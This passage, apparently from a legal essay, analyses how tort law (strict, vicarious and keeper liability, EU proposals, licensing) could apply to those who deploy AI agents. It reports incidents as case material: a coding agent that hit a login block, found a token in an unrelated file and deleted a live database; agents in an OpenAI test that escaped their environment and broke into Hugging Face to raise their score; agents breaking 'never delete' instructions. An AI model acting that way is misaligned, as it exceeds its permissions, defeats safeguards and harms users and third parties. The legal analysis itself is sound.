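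Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models is plainly not in common usage, because it takes enormous computing resources. That's persuasive for the few companies that can afford those resources, but less so for deployers, since anyone with a credit card can run the finished product. Deployers are more exposed than developers in one respect, though. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users, and a deployer is a user.

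In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil also proposes letting people sue AI companies for more than ordinary compensation over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. No court can make a company pay after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the court, so he would make the company pay for that larger risk when a smaller accident occurs. A similar charge would be hard to justify against a small business whose agent had deleted some bookings.

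In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), Georgetown law professor David Vladeck examined liability for driverless cars. He thought existing law was adequate as long as people could trace a machine's conduct to a human instruction or a defect. For accidents that nobody can explain, he proposed strict liability for the manufacturer, or for the group of companies that had built the car together. They could spread the cost across all their customers, and the injured person would not have to pay for an expensive search for a fault that might not exist. Accidents involving AI agents are often easier to explain. The command log at PocketOS, for example, recorded what the agent had done and whose token it had used.

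Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) comes closest to covering deployers, because she asks whether particular uses of AI are abnormally dangerous. Her main example is a tool that American hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. According to a study she cites, 17.7% of the patients the tool selected were Black, and the figure would have been 46.5% if the tool had correctly judged how ill patients were. Henson applies the six factors from 1977 and finds that three favour strict liability: the risk is high, the harm is great, and reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

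For AI, she would then remove the common usage factor from the test, partly because people can't accept the risks of systems they don't know are being used on them. She would also remove the factor about whether the activity suits its location, and add one about harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care.

The new factor fits awkwardly with the 2010 test, which requires a *foreseeable* risk, because Henson treats the lack of foresight as a reason for liability. The factor would also count for less each time a published accident, such as the one at PocketOS, made the next one easier to foresee. Henson also limits strict liability to harm to people, land and property, which leaves out purely financial losses.

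### Lior's comparison with employees

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior (2020) argues for strict liability from a different starting point, vicarious liability. Under this rule, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a bakery's courier carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the cyclist can sue the bakery.

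Lior argues that an AI system is like an employee with no money. It can't pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make it more careful. The victim therefore needs to recover damages from the person behind it, whom she calls the principal. Making the principal pay encourages them to choose the system carefully, supervise it, buy insurance and limit how much they use it.

The principal is whoever has the most power to monitor and direct the system, and there can be more than one. Lior's example is a security robot that malfunctions and runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. The centre is a principal because it chose the robot's route and could watch it. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal. Lior (2024) adds in *Holding AI Accountable* that joint principals should each be liable for the whole loss.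 She expects the developer to be the responsible party in a technology's early years, and the operator or owner more often as its use spreads.

PocketOS, which assigned the task, would probably be a principal. The maker of Cursor, whose guardrails failed to stop the deletion, might be one too. If both were principals, a rental firm with a valid claim could recover its full damages from either company, and the two would then have to settle their shares between themselves.

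Ramakrishnan thinks the comparison fits AI poorly. An employer is normally liable only if the employee did something legally wrong, which usually means the employee was careless, so the cyclist still has to prove the courier rode badly. Somebody suing over an agent would likewise have to prove the agent was careless, and it's unclear what that means. A court could compare the agent's error rate with that of human professionals, but once nearly all professionals use the same model, its error rate can hardly be worse than theirs. For an agent that runs a whole house and accidentally burns it down, there may be no sensible comparison.

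Lior avoids this problem by making the principal directly liable, whether or not the agent was at fault. But the comparison with employees then gives the rule little support, because the bakery doesn't pay when a careful courier has an unavoidable accident, while Lior's principal would.

Lior and Ramakrishnan also disagree about agents that stray from their task. An employer isn't liable for what employees do entirely for their own purposes. Lior believes this limit is irrelevant to AI, because an AI system has only the purposes its makers and users give it. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. He thinks calling that part of the job would strain the existing rule. The attack on Hugging Face is easier to treat as part of the job, because the agents were trying to get a better score on the work OpenAI had set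 them.

His strongest examples concern developers, and some don't apply to deployers. For example, he objects that once strangers download a model, it no longer works on its developer's behalf. But it does work on behalf of whoever runs it, so vicarious liability fits deployers better than developers.

He concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage. Negligence law often gives no remedy to someone who loses only money, but an employer is liable when an employee commits fraud in the course of the job. If a shop tells its AI agent to keep the business profitable and the agent tricks a supplier out of $10,000, vicarious liability would let the supplier recover from the shop. The court could also decide more easily whether the agent had done wrong, by asking whether the same conduct would be fraud if a person did it.

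### Treating the agent's acts as the deployer's own

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face, people on an online forum debated a more drastic version of this idea, which would hold anyone who deploys an AI model responsible for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. OpenAI would count as having hacked Hugging Face. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The rule would cover criminal as well as civil liability, and a company would be liable even if it deployed somebody else's free model.

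Several people accepted the civil liability but rejected the criminal liability. One of them objected that making a dog's owner pay for the stitches is different from treating the owner as though he had bitten the victim. Others doubted that a jury would ever find that software intended anything, in which case a rule meant to be strict would let everyone off. Ramakrishnan is less troubled by this because he thinks an agent that pursues ends in the service of its goals has an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

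Strict criminal liability would be especially hard on small deployers. OpenAI chose the test, the model and the safeguards, but a florist whose bookkeeping agent broke into a supplier's system might have chosen only the subscription. A conviction would punish her for a decision she didn't make and may not have been able to prevent. If she only had to pay for the damage, she could insure against it.

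The best argument in the debate was that negligence gives companies a reason not to look for risks, because a test that reveals a danger can turn a case they would have won into one they lose. Strict liability removes that reason, since a company has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger. The firm in the previous section, whose consultant warned it about a powerful token, would owe its customer the same compensation even if it had never commissioned the warning.

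Ramakrishnan thinks this solves only part of the problem. A developer that knew of a danger can still face punitive damages. Strict liability also makes evidence about causation more damaging, since causation is most of what the victim has left to prove. A developer might prefer to publish a model for anyone to download, because it would then have no logs connecting the model to a crime. Under negligence, a court could at least hold that choice against the developer.

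Strict liability removes a reason for deployers to avoid warnings, but it gives them a stronger reason to avoid keeping logs. A strict rule would therefore also need a rule on records, such as a presumption that the agent caused the damage if its deployer had a duty to keep logs and didn't.

### Objections to a general rule

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all harm from AI. He points out that an exercise treadmill with AI in it is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. This is a good reason not to have one rule for everything with AI in it, but it isn't an objection to Weil and Henson's proposals, which would confine strict liability to especially dangerous models or uses.

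Henderson's objection from fairness is harder to answer. Suppose two firms each lose a customer's records despite taking every reasonable precaution, the first through a clerk's mistake and the second through an AI agent's. Henderson argues that no current theory of tort law can justify giving only the second customer a remedy. A supporter of strict liability could reply that agents work faster than clerks and fail in stranger ways. That may be true of some agents, but it supports a rule based on speed or danger, which would also cover some machines without AI.

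People also worry about a flood of lawsuits. One participant in the online debate imagined a jury siding with a man whose home-made deck had collapsed after he followed a chatbot's advice. Strict liability would probably bring more claims, because victims who can't prove carelessness would have a case. But each claim would be simpler, without rival experts on what a reasonable deployer does, and Shavell thinks neither strict liability nor negligence has consistently lower litigation costs. Disclaimers would block some claims from a deployer's customers, but they wouldn't bind a stranger whose server the agent had crashed.

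Henderson and Lior both think existing law can adapt, although Lior counts vicarious liability as part of existing law and Henderson relies more on negligence and product liability. Henderson prefers field-specific legislation for potential catastrophes. Tort law has coped with new machines before, though it took decades.

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, proposes a compromise between the two rules because he thinks strict liability could overburden people who use systems that are unpredictable by design. He suggests a short list of duties, including monitoring the system, having an emergency brake and keeping it patched. Anyone who doesn't fulfil these duties is presumed negligent, while anyone who does is liable only if the victim proves negligence in the usual way. This would suit non-experts, who would know in advance what the law expected of them, but the list would need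 to include permissions and backups to prevent many of the accidents in the incident records.

### Deployers who can't pay

Strict liability works badly against deployers who are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what they owe or too hard to find. Ramakrishnan makes this point about developers facing trillion-dollar disasters, but it also applies to small firms facing much smaller losses.

Suppose a firm has $300,000 in assets and an agent with a 1% chance each year of destroying $5 million worth of other people's property. For $1,000 a year, the firm could divide up the agent's access so that the worst accident would cost $500,000, reducing the expected harm by $45,000 a year. Under strict liability, a selfish firm wouldn't spend the money, because either accident would take everything it has. Under negligence, the same firm would spend it, because a firm that has taken reasonable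 care owes nothing, and avoiding a 1% chance of losing $300,000 is worth $3,000 a year.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covers the full $5 million would charge much less for the safer set-up if it could tell the two apart, which is doubtful for now. As Rachum-Twaig notes, it's hard to price a risk that nobody can assess. Lior reports that companies such as Munich Re already sell policies for AI risks, and expects them to set better premiums as they collect more claims. Insurance also weakens the deployer's own motive for care unless the deployer pays part of each loss.

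Henson borrows a scheme from the nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every operator of a nuclear plant must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, all the other operators contribute, up to a limit. This gives victims a large fund and caps the industry's losses. The scheme could work for a dozen developers of advanced models. Collecting a share from every small business that deploys an agent would be harder, and careful businesses might resent paying for careless ones.

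### European proposals for operator liability

The European Parliament proposed a similar combination of strict liability and insurance in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission for a new law and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. It defined high risk by a system's potential to cause harm in a way that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain financial losses.

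"Operator" covered two parties. The frontend operator controlled a risk connected with the system and benefited from running it, which roughly describes a deployer. The backend operator defined the system's features and supplied data and continuing support, as many developers do. If both were liable, the victim could have claimed the full amount from either. For AI that wasn't high-risk, operators would have been liable only for fault, but they would have had to prove they had taken care, a rule close to Rachum-Twaig's presumption of negligence.

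The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 was milder. It kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. It left the question of strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the directive took effect. That review will not take place, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

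Strict liability still has supporters in Europe. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, by the Italian law scholar Andrea Bertolini, recommended it for high-risk systems. Under his proposal, victims would sue a single operator, the one best placed to control the risk and manage its cost, and that operator could then recover money from others in the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has asked the European Commission to include general-purpose systems. The EU's new product liability rules already make developers pay for some defects without proof of fault, but there is still no EU-wide equivalent for deployers.

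If strict liability applied to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, it would cover software that screens job applicants but not the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Including every general-purpose system would cover the coding agent, but also millions of harmless uses. A list based on what an agent can do unsupervised, such as deleting other people's data or spending their money, would target dangerous deployments more precisely, and a deployer could avoid strict liability by removing the agent's permission to do those things.

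## Liability of keepers of animals and owners of dangerous things

Strict liability for dangerous activities depends on how a court describes what the defendant was doing. Some much older rules, known as keeper liability, make whoever has charge of a particular animal or thing pay for the harm it does. Lawmakers and judges developed these rules for tigers, horses, reservoirs and cars, so a court could apply them to an AI agent only by analogy, and a legislature would have to pass a new law. The rules are still a useful model because they have long applied to things that their keepers can't fully control.

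### Wild animals and the "one bite" rule

Under the common law, the owner of a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable for harm caused by the dangerous tendencies of its kind. Lior gives the usual justification, that the owner exposes other people to an abnormal risk by keeping such an unpredictable animal.

The owner of a tame animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers call this the "one free bite" rule, because owners often learn that a dog is dangerous from its first bite. The name is slightly misleading, because a dog that lunges at every visitor has given enough warning without biting anyone, and an owner who carelessly lets a dog run loose may be liable in negligence for the first bite.

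Many American states have changed the rule for dogs. California makes the owner pay for a first bite even if the dog had never shown aggression, while Texas keeps the older rule.

Deployers would be strictly liable for every accident if courts treated agents as wild animals, but only after some warning if courts treated them as tame ones. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had behaved well on a practice inbox before it deleted her emails. Had the emails belonged to somebody else, the tame-animal rule would probably not have made her strictly liable, because she had had no warning. If she had then run the same agent on the same person's inbox and it had deleted emails again, she would have had to pay however closely she was watching.

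### England's Animals Act and the panicking horses

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced these common-law rules. It makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species strictly liable for any damage the animal causes. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe.

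For other animals, the keeper is strictly liable if three conditions hold:

- The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- This was due to a characteristic that animals of the species don't normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

The leading case on the second condition is *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), which went to the House of Lords, then the highest court. One night in August 1996, something unknown terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and fled about a mile to a main road, where one ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the horses' keepers, Andrew and Susan Henley, hadn't been negligent.

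The horses had behaved normally for frightened horses, which often bolt. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported that the Lords still held the Henleys strictly liable, by three votes to two, because horses panic like this only in particular circumstances. Lord Nicholls saw a policy argument for making people bear the risk of keeping an animal they know can be dangerous, and another for expecting everyone to put up with the ordinary risks of common animals. He thought Parliament had already chosen between them.

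Some agents behave rather like those horses. They do routine work until something blocks them, then look for a way around it, as PocketOS's agent did when it hit a login problem and searched for a token. If a rule like this covered agents, a deployer who knew of the tendency would be liable even if he had put good safeguards in place.

Lord Nicholls thought the rule might not cover a cow that stumbled and fell on somebody, because a cow's weight makes it dangerous at all times. By the same reasoning, the rule might not cover an agent that misreads one invoice in a thousand whatever the circumstances.

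The dangerous characteristic must also have caused the damage. In the High Court case *Schoultz v Ball* (2022), a taxi hit a loose horse on a main road and a passenger suffered a severe brain injury. According to Horse & Hound, the judge found that the horse had probably been standing there calmly, and the claim against its owner failed. A deployer might escape liability for the same reason if an agent made a few ordinary requests to a website that happened to crash.

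Judges and academics have criticised this part of the Act for fifty years, according to a judgment quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025). One complaint is that nearly all dangerous behaviour is either abnormal for the species or normal in some particular circumstances, so the second condition excludes very little. A government consultation in 2009 and two bills led to no change (Mulheron, *Principles of Tort Law*, 2016).

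### Working animals in Germany

Under section 833 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, the keeper of an animal must pay compensation if it kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves his occupation, business or livelihood can escape liability by proving that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care.

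*Rewilding in Germany* (2026), a legal briefing from the Lifescape Project, an environmental charity, lists farm animals, shepherd dogs and guide dogs as working animals. Keepers of pets and of horses kept as a hobby are strictly liable. So is a business that runs a deer park, because deer are wild animals even when they are kept for income.

By analogy, the agent at PocketOS would count as a working animal. The company would have to prove that it had taken care, and could use its logs, settings and backups to do so. This burden makes sense because the deployer usually has the records and the victim doesn't. It would also be fairer than strict liability to a deployer who had sensibly restricted the agent's access but whose model still failed.

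A hobbyist would be worse off than a company, since an agent run for fun is closer to a pet. That seems backwards for agents. The exception protects people who need an animal to make a living, but a business that profits from an agent can usually insure against its accidents more easily than a student experimenting at home. Switzerland avoids this problem because article 56 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911) lets any keeper escape liability by proving due care.

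### Reservoirs, oxygen cylinders and other things

The classic English case on dangerous things is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had contractors build a reservoir, and the water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule in the case, someone who makes an unusual use of his land by keeping something there that is likely to do harm if it escapes must contain it at his own risk. The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities grew partly out of this case, although, as Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* points out, American courts haven't always cited it favourably.

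English courts now confine the rule in Rylands v Fletcher to exceptionally dangerous things that escape and damage somebody's interest in land. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face, but stolen credentials and copied code almost certainly fall outside the rule.

France has a much broader rule. Under article 1242 of its Civil Code, people are liable for harm caused by things in their keeping, whether or not the thing is dangerous or the keeper is at fault. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In the *Franck* case (1941), a thief had killed a postman with a stolen car, and the court held that the car's owner was no longer its keeper.

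French courts sometimes split the role of keeper in two. In 1956 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, considered a case in which cylinders of liquid oxygen had exploded during delivery. The carrier had decided how to move the cylinders but may have had no control over what was inside them, and the court held that judges must consider this before treating a carrier as the keeper. A manufacturer can therefore remain the keeper of a thing's structure, while whoever handles it is the keeper of its behaviour. It's unsettled whether software counts as a thing for this purpose. If it does, the developer of an agent looks like the keeper of its structure and the deployer like the keeper of its behaviour.

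Under article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code, someone who causes harm through a dangerous activity must pay damages unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to avoid the harm. Article 2051 covers harm caused by things in a person's custody. Article 2052 covers harm caused by animals, including lost and escaped ones, and applies to the owner or to whoever is using the animal at the time. To avoid liability under articles 2051 and 2052, the defendant must prove that a chance event outside their control caused the harm, and proof of care is not enough.

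A deployer whose agent had been hijacked might argue that the attack was such an event. This defence would be weak for a business that let the agent read email from strangers, because prompt injection is well known. It would be stronger if the attacker had used a previously unknown flaw.

### Borrowed cars and rented agents

In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), Florida's supreme court held that a car is a dangerous instrumentality, a thing so risky in use that an owner who lets somebody drive it must pay if that person drives negligently. Unlike in negligent entrustment, the owner is liable even if they chose the driver carefully. State law now limits what a private owner owes for injuries after lending a car to $100,000 per person and $300,000 per accident, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses if the driver has too little insurance.

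An API token could be treated like the car, with the agent as its driver. A deployer who gave the agent a token would then be liable if the agent used it badly. In *Susco Car Rental System v. Leonard* (1959), a rental firm was liable even though its customer had broken the rental contract by letting someone else drive. Crane's written safety rules would likewise be no defence. But Florida excuses an owner whose car has been stolen, and Crane could reply that nobody had given the agent the token, which it had found in an unrelated file. A court would also have to decide what counts as negligence by an agent, a difficulty that Ramakrishnan also raises about vicarious liability.

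In 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which stops states from holding a car rental or leasing firm liable merely because it owns the car, as long as the firm itself wasn't negligent or guilty of a crime. Florida's supreme court accepted in 2011 that the amendment overrides the state's rule.

AI companies in effect rent out agents by the month, and they might ask Congress for protection from liability like that given to car rental firms. Their case would be weaker, because a rental firm has little control over a car once the customer drives away, while an AI company can change the model, monitor its use and cut off the customer at any time.

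| Rule | Who pays | How they can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Common law, wild animals | Owner | Care is no defence |
| Common law, tame animals | Owner | Had no reason to know of an unusual dangerous tendency |
| England, animals of ordinary species | Keeper | Didn't know of the dangerous characteristic |
| Germany, working animals | Keeper | Proves reasonable care |
| Germany, other kept animals | Keeper | Care is no defence |
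| France, things | Whoever has use, direction and control | Proves an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside cause |
| Italy, dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | Proves every suitable measure |
| Italy, things and animals | Custodian, owner or user | Proves a chance event |
| Florida, cars | Owner who lets someone drive | Driver wasn't negligent, or the car was stolen |

### Who keeps an agent?

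Either the developer or the deployer could be an AI agent's keeper. Most agents run on a model that the developer hosts and can change overnight, while the deployer decides what job the agent does and which files it can reach.

To identify an animal's keeper, German courts look for the person who has lasting power to make decisions about the animal and uses it in their own interest. According to the Lifescape Project, the courts consider who decides the animal's fate and care, who benefits from it, and who pays for its upkeep and insurance. A deployer decides whether the agent runs, benefits from its work and pays the subscription. The developer decides when to retrain or retire the model and collects the fees. An animal can have several keepers, so a German court wouldn't have to choose between the deployer and the developer.

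Someone who contracts to supervise an animal for its keeper can also be liable, unless they prove they took proper care. A consultant hired to look after a florist's AI agent would be in the supervisor's position, and the florist would remain the keeper.

The English definition, which is based on owning or possessing the animal, is awkward for a hosted agent that the deployer merely subscribes to. It works better for a model that someone has downloaded. But some details of the *Animals Act 1971* would be worth copying:

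- A keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. The same rule would cover a deployer who forgot about an OpenClaw assistant that still woke up every 30 minutes.
- A person who takes in an animal only to stop it causing damage, or to return it, doesn't become its keeper. A cloud company that froze a runaway agent would need similar protection.
- The head of a household is a keeper of any animal that a child under sixteen in that household owns, which would be a simple rule for teenagers' agents.

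Updates make the question harder. Suppose a deployer gives an agent access to a customer database in January, the developer updates the model in March, and the agent wipes the database in April. An expert reruns the job 100 times with each version. The old model deletes the data once and the new one 20 times, so the update accounts for 95% of the new model's risk of deleting the data. The French split would then favour holding the developer liable, as keeper of the structure.

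But suppose the expert also finds that neither version can delete anything if the deployer withholds permission to delete. Then both parties could have prevented the loss. The split between structure and behaviour works well for an exploding cylinder, where the cause is clearly inside, but an agent's decision to delete something depends on both the model and its surroundings. Courts would therefore often have to hold both parties liable and let them divide the damages between themselves.

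Like other strict rules, keeper liability fails if nobody can find the person responsible. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers an extreme case, in which AI systems copy themselves and earn money but nobody can trace their owner. Fagan notes that property law can already give abandoned property a new owner. In England, someone who lawfully detains a stray horse and gives the required notice becomes its owner if nobody properly claims it within 96 hours, not counting weekends and holidays. A similar rule might let a cloud company shut down or delete an unclaimed agent, but it wouldn't compensate the people the agent had already harmed.

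### When a tendency becomes known

A deployer who has read about PocketOS could hardly deny having any knowledge of agents' harmful tendencies. Whether that knowledge is enough for strict liability depends on which rule for animals a court applies by analogy.

In England, a keeper need only know that the species has the dangerous tendency. The judge in *Schoultz v Ball* restated this rule, so a horse owner who knows that horses bolt needn't have seen her own horse do it. By the same reasoning, a deployer who knew that coding agents sometimes search for tokens when blocked would be liable the first time his own agent did so. But the rule requires actual knowledge, so a florist who had never read about any of these incidents would escape liability under it. This slightly rewards people who don't follow the news. The American wording is better in this respect because it includes owners who had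 reason to know.

The American rule has a different weakness because it covers only tendencies that are unusual for the animal's kind. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all five current models repeated some of the reported accidents. If every agent has the tendency, it's normal for agents, and a court that treats them as tame animals has no basis for strict liability, however well publicized the accidents are. A victim would have to argue that agents should be treated as wild animals. Under the *Mirvahedy* rule, a tendency that every agent shares can still count if it appears only in particular circumstances.

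A new version of a model may be better or worse than the last one, so a deployer who knows that Opus 4.6 was prone to risky actions doesn't necessarily know the same about its successor. A sensible rule would probably assume that the tendency remains until there's good evidence that the developer has fixed it.

### Which agents resemble wild animals

Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggests treating especially risky AI, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and other systems like domestic ones. Lior agrees that weapons are easy to classify but thinks the line is arbitrary for most systems. Developers have trained all of them to do what people want, so in a sense all are domesticated, and nobody understands their inner workings well enough to tell which are dangerous.

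A court could avoid some of this difficulty by considering the agent's access and safeguards as well as the model. The agent in OpenAI's hacking test, which ran without the usual safeguards, is a good candidate for the wild category. It seems to meet both parts of the English definition of a dangerous species, since few people keep such agents and they are likely to cause severe damage if they escape. A coding agent that millions of people use would fail the first part.

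But an animal stays in the same category. In Germany, a deer in an enclosure is still legally a wild animal. The same AI model, however, can sort mail with read-only access in the morning and control a company's live servers in the afternoon. A legislature would therefore have to classify deployments rather than models, for example by using the list of unsupervised actions suggested above for strict liability.

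### The animal comparison and its critics

*Robots as Animals* (Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, 2009) makes the best-known case for comparing robots to domestic animals. It argues that both are partly autonomous, so a robot's owner should be liable for supervising it negligently. A year later, Kelley and colleagues distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that the dangerous ones might be banned or restricted, as some dogs are. The 2009 proposal rests on negligence, so one can accept the comparison with animals without accepting strict liability.

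Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They agree that makers and owners shouldn't escape liability, but they think a robot is simply a somewhat unpredictable manufactured product. People build a robot's hardware and write its software, whereas an animal's owner can only train it.

The philosopher John Danaher replies to them on his blog, in *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He doubts that anyone fully understands a complex robot, since teams build it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. He adds that people have bred domestic animals for many generations, so they aren't purely natural either. His reply is even stronger for language-model agents, because their behaviour comes mostly from training that their developers can't fully explain.

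Danaher adds a point about off switches that could make the law stricter for agents than for animals. In the 1960s the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law doesn't make dog owners install anything similar, probably because most people would find it cruel. If agents have no moral status, no similar objection applies to requiring an off switch for them. Danaher himself thinks that whether machines have moral status depends on how they behave, and he wouldn't rule it out in advance.

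Lior prefers her comparison with employees. She argues that animals have needs and purposes of their own, while people make AI systems to serve human purposes. She also thinks that classifying AI as wild or tame adds little, since both categories are likely to lead to strict liability. This understates how much the categories differ after a first accident, when the owner of a tiger must pay and the owner of a gentle dog usually doesn't.

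### Instructions, identical copies and lost money

One difference between agents and animals that affects how well these rules would work is that agents follow instructions. German keeper liability covers harm from an animal's own unpredictable behaviour, so it may not apply if carriage horses injure someone while just doing what the coachman tells them. Similarly, the rule would not cover a deployer who orders an agent to flood a website with requests, but he would be liable for his own act anyway.

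Most accidents in the incident records are less clear, because the agent missed a hazard while doing its job. Courts could reasonably treat the harmful step as the agent's own behaviour if the deployer hadn't asked for it. They should be wary of treating an instruction such as "never delete anything" as equivalent to a fence, because agents have repeatedly broken such rules.

Agents also come in identical copies, so a bad update can change thousands of them on the same day, whereas one horse bolting has little bearing on whether a neighbour's horse does. This matters a great deal for insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $20,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing around $2 million. If they all depend on one shared fault, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing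 in most years and $200 million in a bad one.

Even independent risks can worry insurers. After *Mirvahedy*, Horse & Hound's *Lords rule on owner liability* quoted a broker who warned that insurers might stop offering liability cover to horse owners. A keeper rule for agents would be more likely to work if developers shared the cost of faults that their updates spread to everyone.

Keeper liability fits AI agents worst in the kinds of harm it covers. Section 833 covers death, injury and damage to things. Some German courts have treated wiping data as damage to the disk that held it, but in a case like PocketOS the disk belongs to the cloud company, not to the firms that lost their bookings. Keeper liability would therefore often exclude purely financial losses, as negligence does, and Rachum-Twaig notes that tort rules can also miss breaches of privacy. French law compensates financial loss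 more readily. Elsewhere, a legislature that extended its animal rules to agents would have to cover lost data and money expressly, or the rules would leave out many victims.

### Do strict dog-bite laws prevent bites?

Danaher and Lior argue about fairness and about which comparison fits best, and leave open whether a stricter rule makes owners more careful. Neither offers evidence that strict dog-bite laws reduce injuries. Such evidence would strengthen the case for keeper liability.

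Differences between American states could help answer this. A researcher could look at how hospital treatment for bites changed after a state dropped the one-bite rule, and compare that with the trend in states that kept it. Counting lawsuits or insurance claims would be misleading, because a stricter law makes it easier to claim for the same bite. The researcher would also have to allow for changes in the number of dogs and for leash laws passed at about the same time.

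Even a clear result would apply only partly to agents, because most dog owners know that dogs can bite and that a lead restrains them, while many deployers don't know what their agent's tokens allow it to do.

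## Licensing, registration and other conditions on deployment

Negligence, strict liability and keeper liability apply only after an agent has harmed somebody. A licensing rule forbids an activity until an official has approved it. For AI agents, the official could approve the person, the model, the use or the level of access.

### What a licence could cover

Licensing deployers would work like licensing drivers. A deployer would have to pass a test before running an agent, perhaps on what access tokens can do and where to keep backups. Licensing models would be more like approving medicines. The developer would have to satisfy a regulator that the model was safe enough, and then anyone could use it.

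A government could also license particular uses, regardless of the model. A clinic might need approval before letting an agent adjust drug doses, but not before letting it book appointments. If the government licensed what agents can access, it could use the list of unsupervised actions suggested earlier for strict liability, so that an agent that can only read files would need no licence.

Most of these licences would probably have made no difference at PocketOS. Crane runs a software company and could probably have passed a general test. A regulator might well have approved Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had judged that none of the model's known problems reached a concerning level. Routine work in a staging environment looks like a harmless use. Only a rule about access would have covered the token that could delete the live database. But Crane didn't know what the token could do, so the rule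 would have to bind Railway, for example by barring it from issuing such tokens to unlicensed customers.

### Registration, identifiers and safe defaults

Registration lets the authorities identify who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't test whether that person is competent. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for two tiers. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may access and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer would get some legal protection, without which careless people would have little reason to register.

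An identifier is useful only if somebody checks it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents to show a credential when they take economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to verify it, much as banks verify their customers. The business would normally learn only which registered entity was behind the agent, but investigators could identify the person behind it.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for China, in which a person proves their identity once and then links each new agent to it. This would suit small operators who do not want to give their legal names to every website their agents visit.

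An agent can have a valid identifier without having permission to do what it is doing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends that firms also check what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and who can pause it or dispute its actions.

Two other conditions are mandatory training and safe defaults. A safe-defaults law would apply to the makers of agent products, who might have to switch on approval for irreversible actions, keep test data separate from live data and set a spending limit. Britain's law of this kind for consumer smart devices has banned universal default passwords since April 2024.

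Safe defaults protect people who are unaware of the danger. Skilled users will want to turn some defaults off, and the law could allow this if they take a deliberate step that the product records. The record would help a court decide whether the deployer had been careless.

### Reasons to act before anyone is hurt

Damages can't undo some losses, such as a death caused by an agent that controls drug pumps. The French-speaking activist described earlier stole records of people's political opinions, and paying those people wouldn't make their opinions private again.

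In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell considered when governments should set safety rules in advance rather than rely on lawsuits. Two of his reasons for setting rules in advance are that the people who cause harm may be unable to pay for it and that victims may never sue. Both apply to many deployers. A licence could require the firm with $300,000 in assets to divide up its agent's access, which it had no selfish reason to do under strict liability, but somebody would have to check that it complied.

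Shavell also thought that people usually know more about their own activities than a regulator does, which favours liability. Many deployers know their own business better than a regulator, but they don't know which precautions to take with an AI agent. A florist wouldn't learn these from the threat of a lawsuit, but she could from a short list of required settings.

Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the dangers, since liability can discourage developers from looking for them. This argument supports licensing models much more than it supports licensing a business, such as a florist, that deploys AI agents.

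### Cost, evasion and outdated tests

A licensing office has to deal with every deployer, whereas a court deals only with the accidents that happen. In the earlier hypothetical example, a million honest deployers each cause $50 of damage a year, or $50 million in total. If a licence cost each of them $150 a year in fees and time, the scheme would cost $150 million, three times what it would save even if it prevented every accident.

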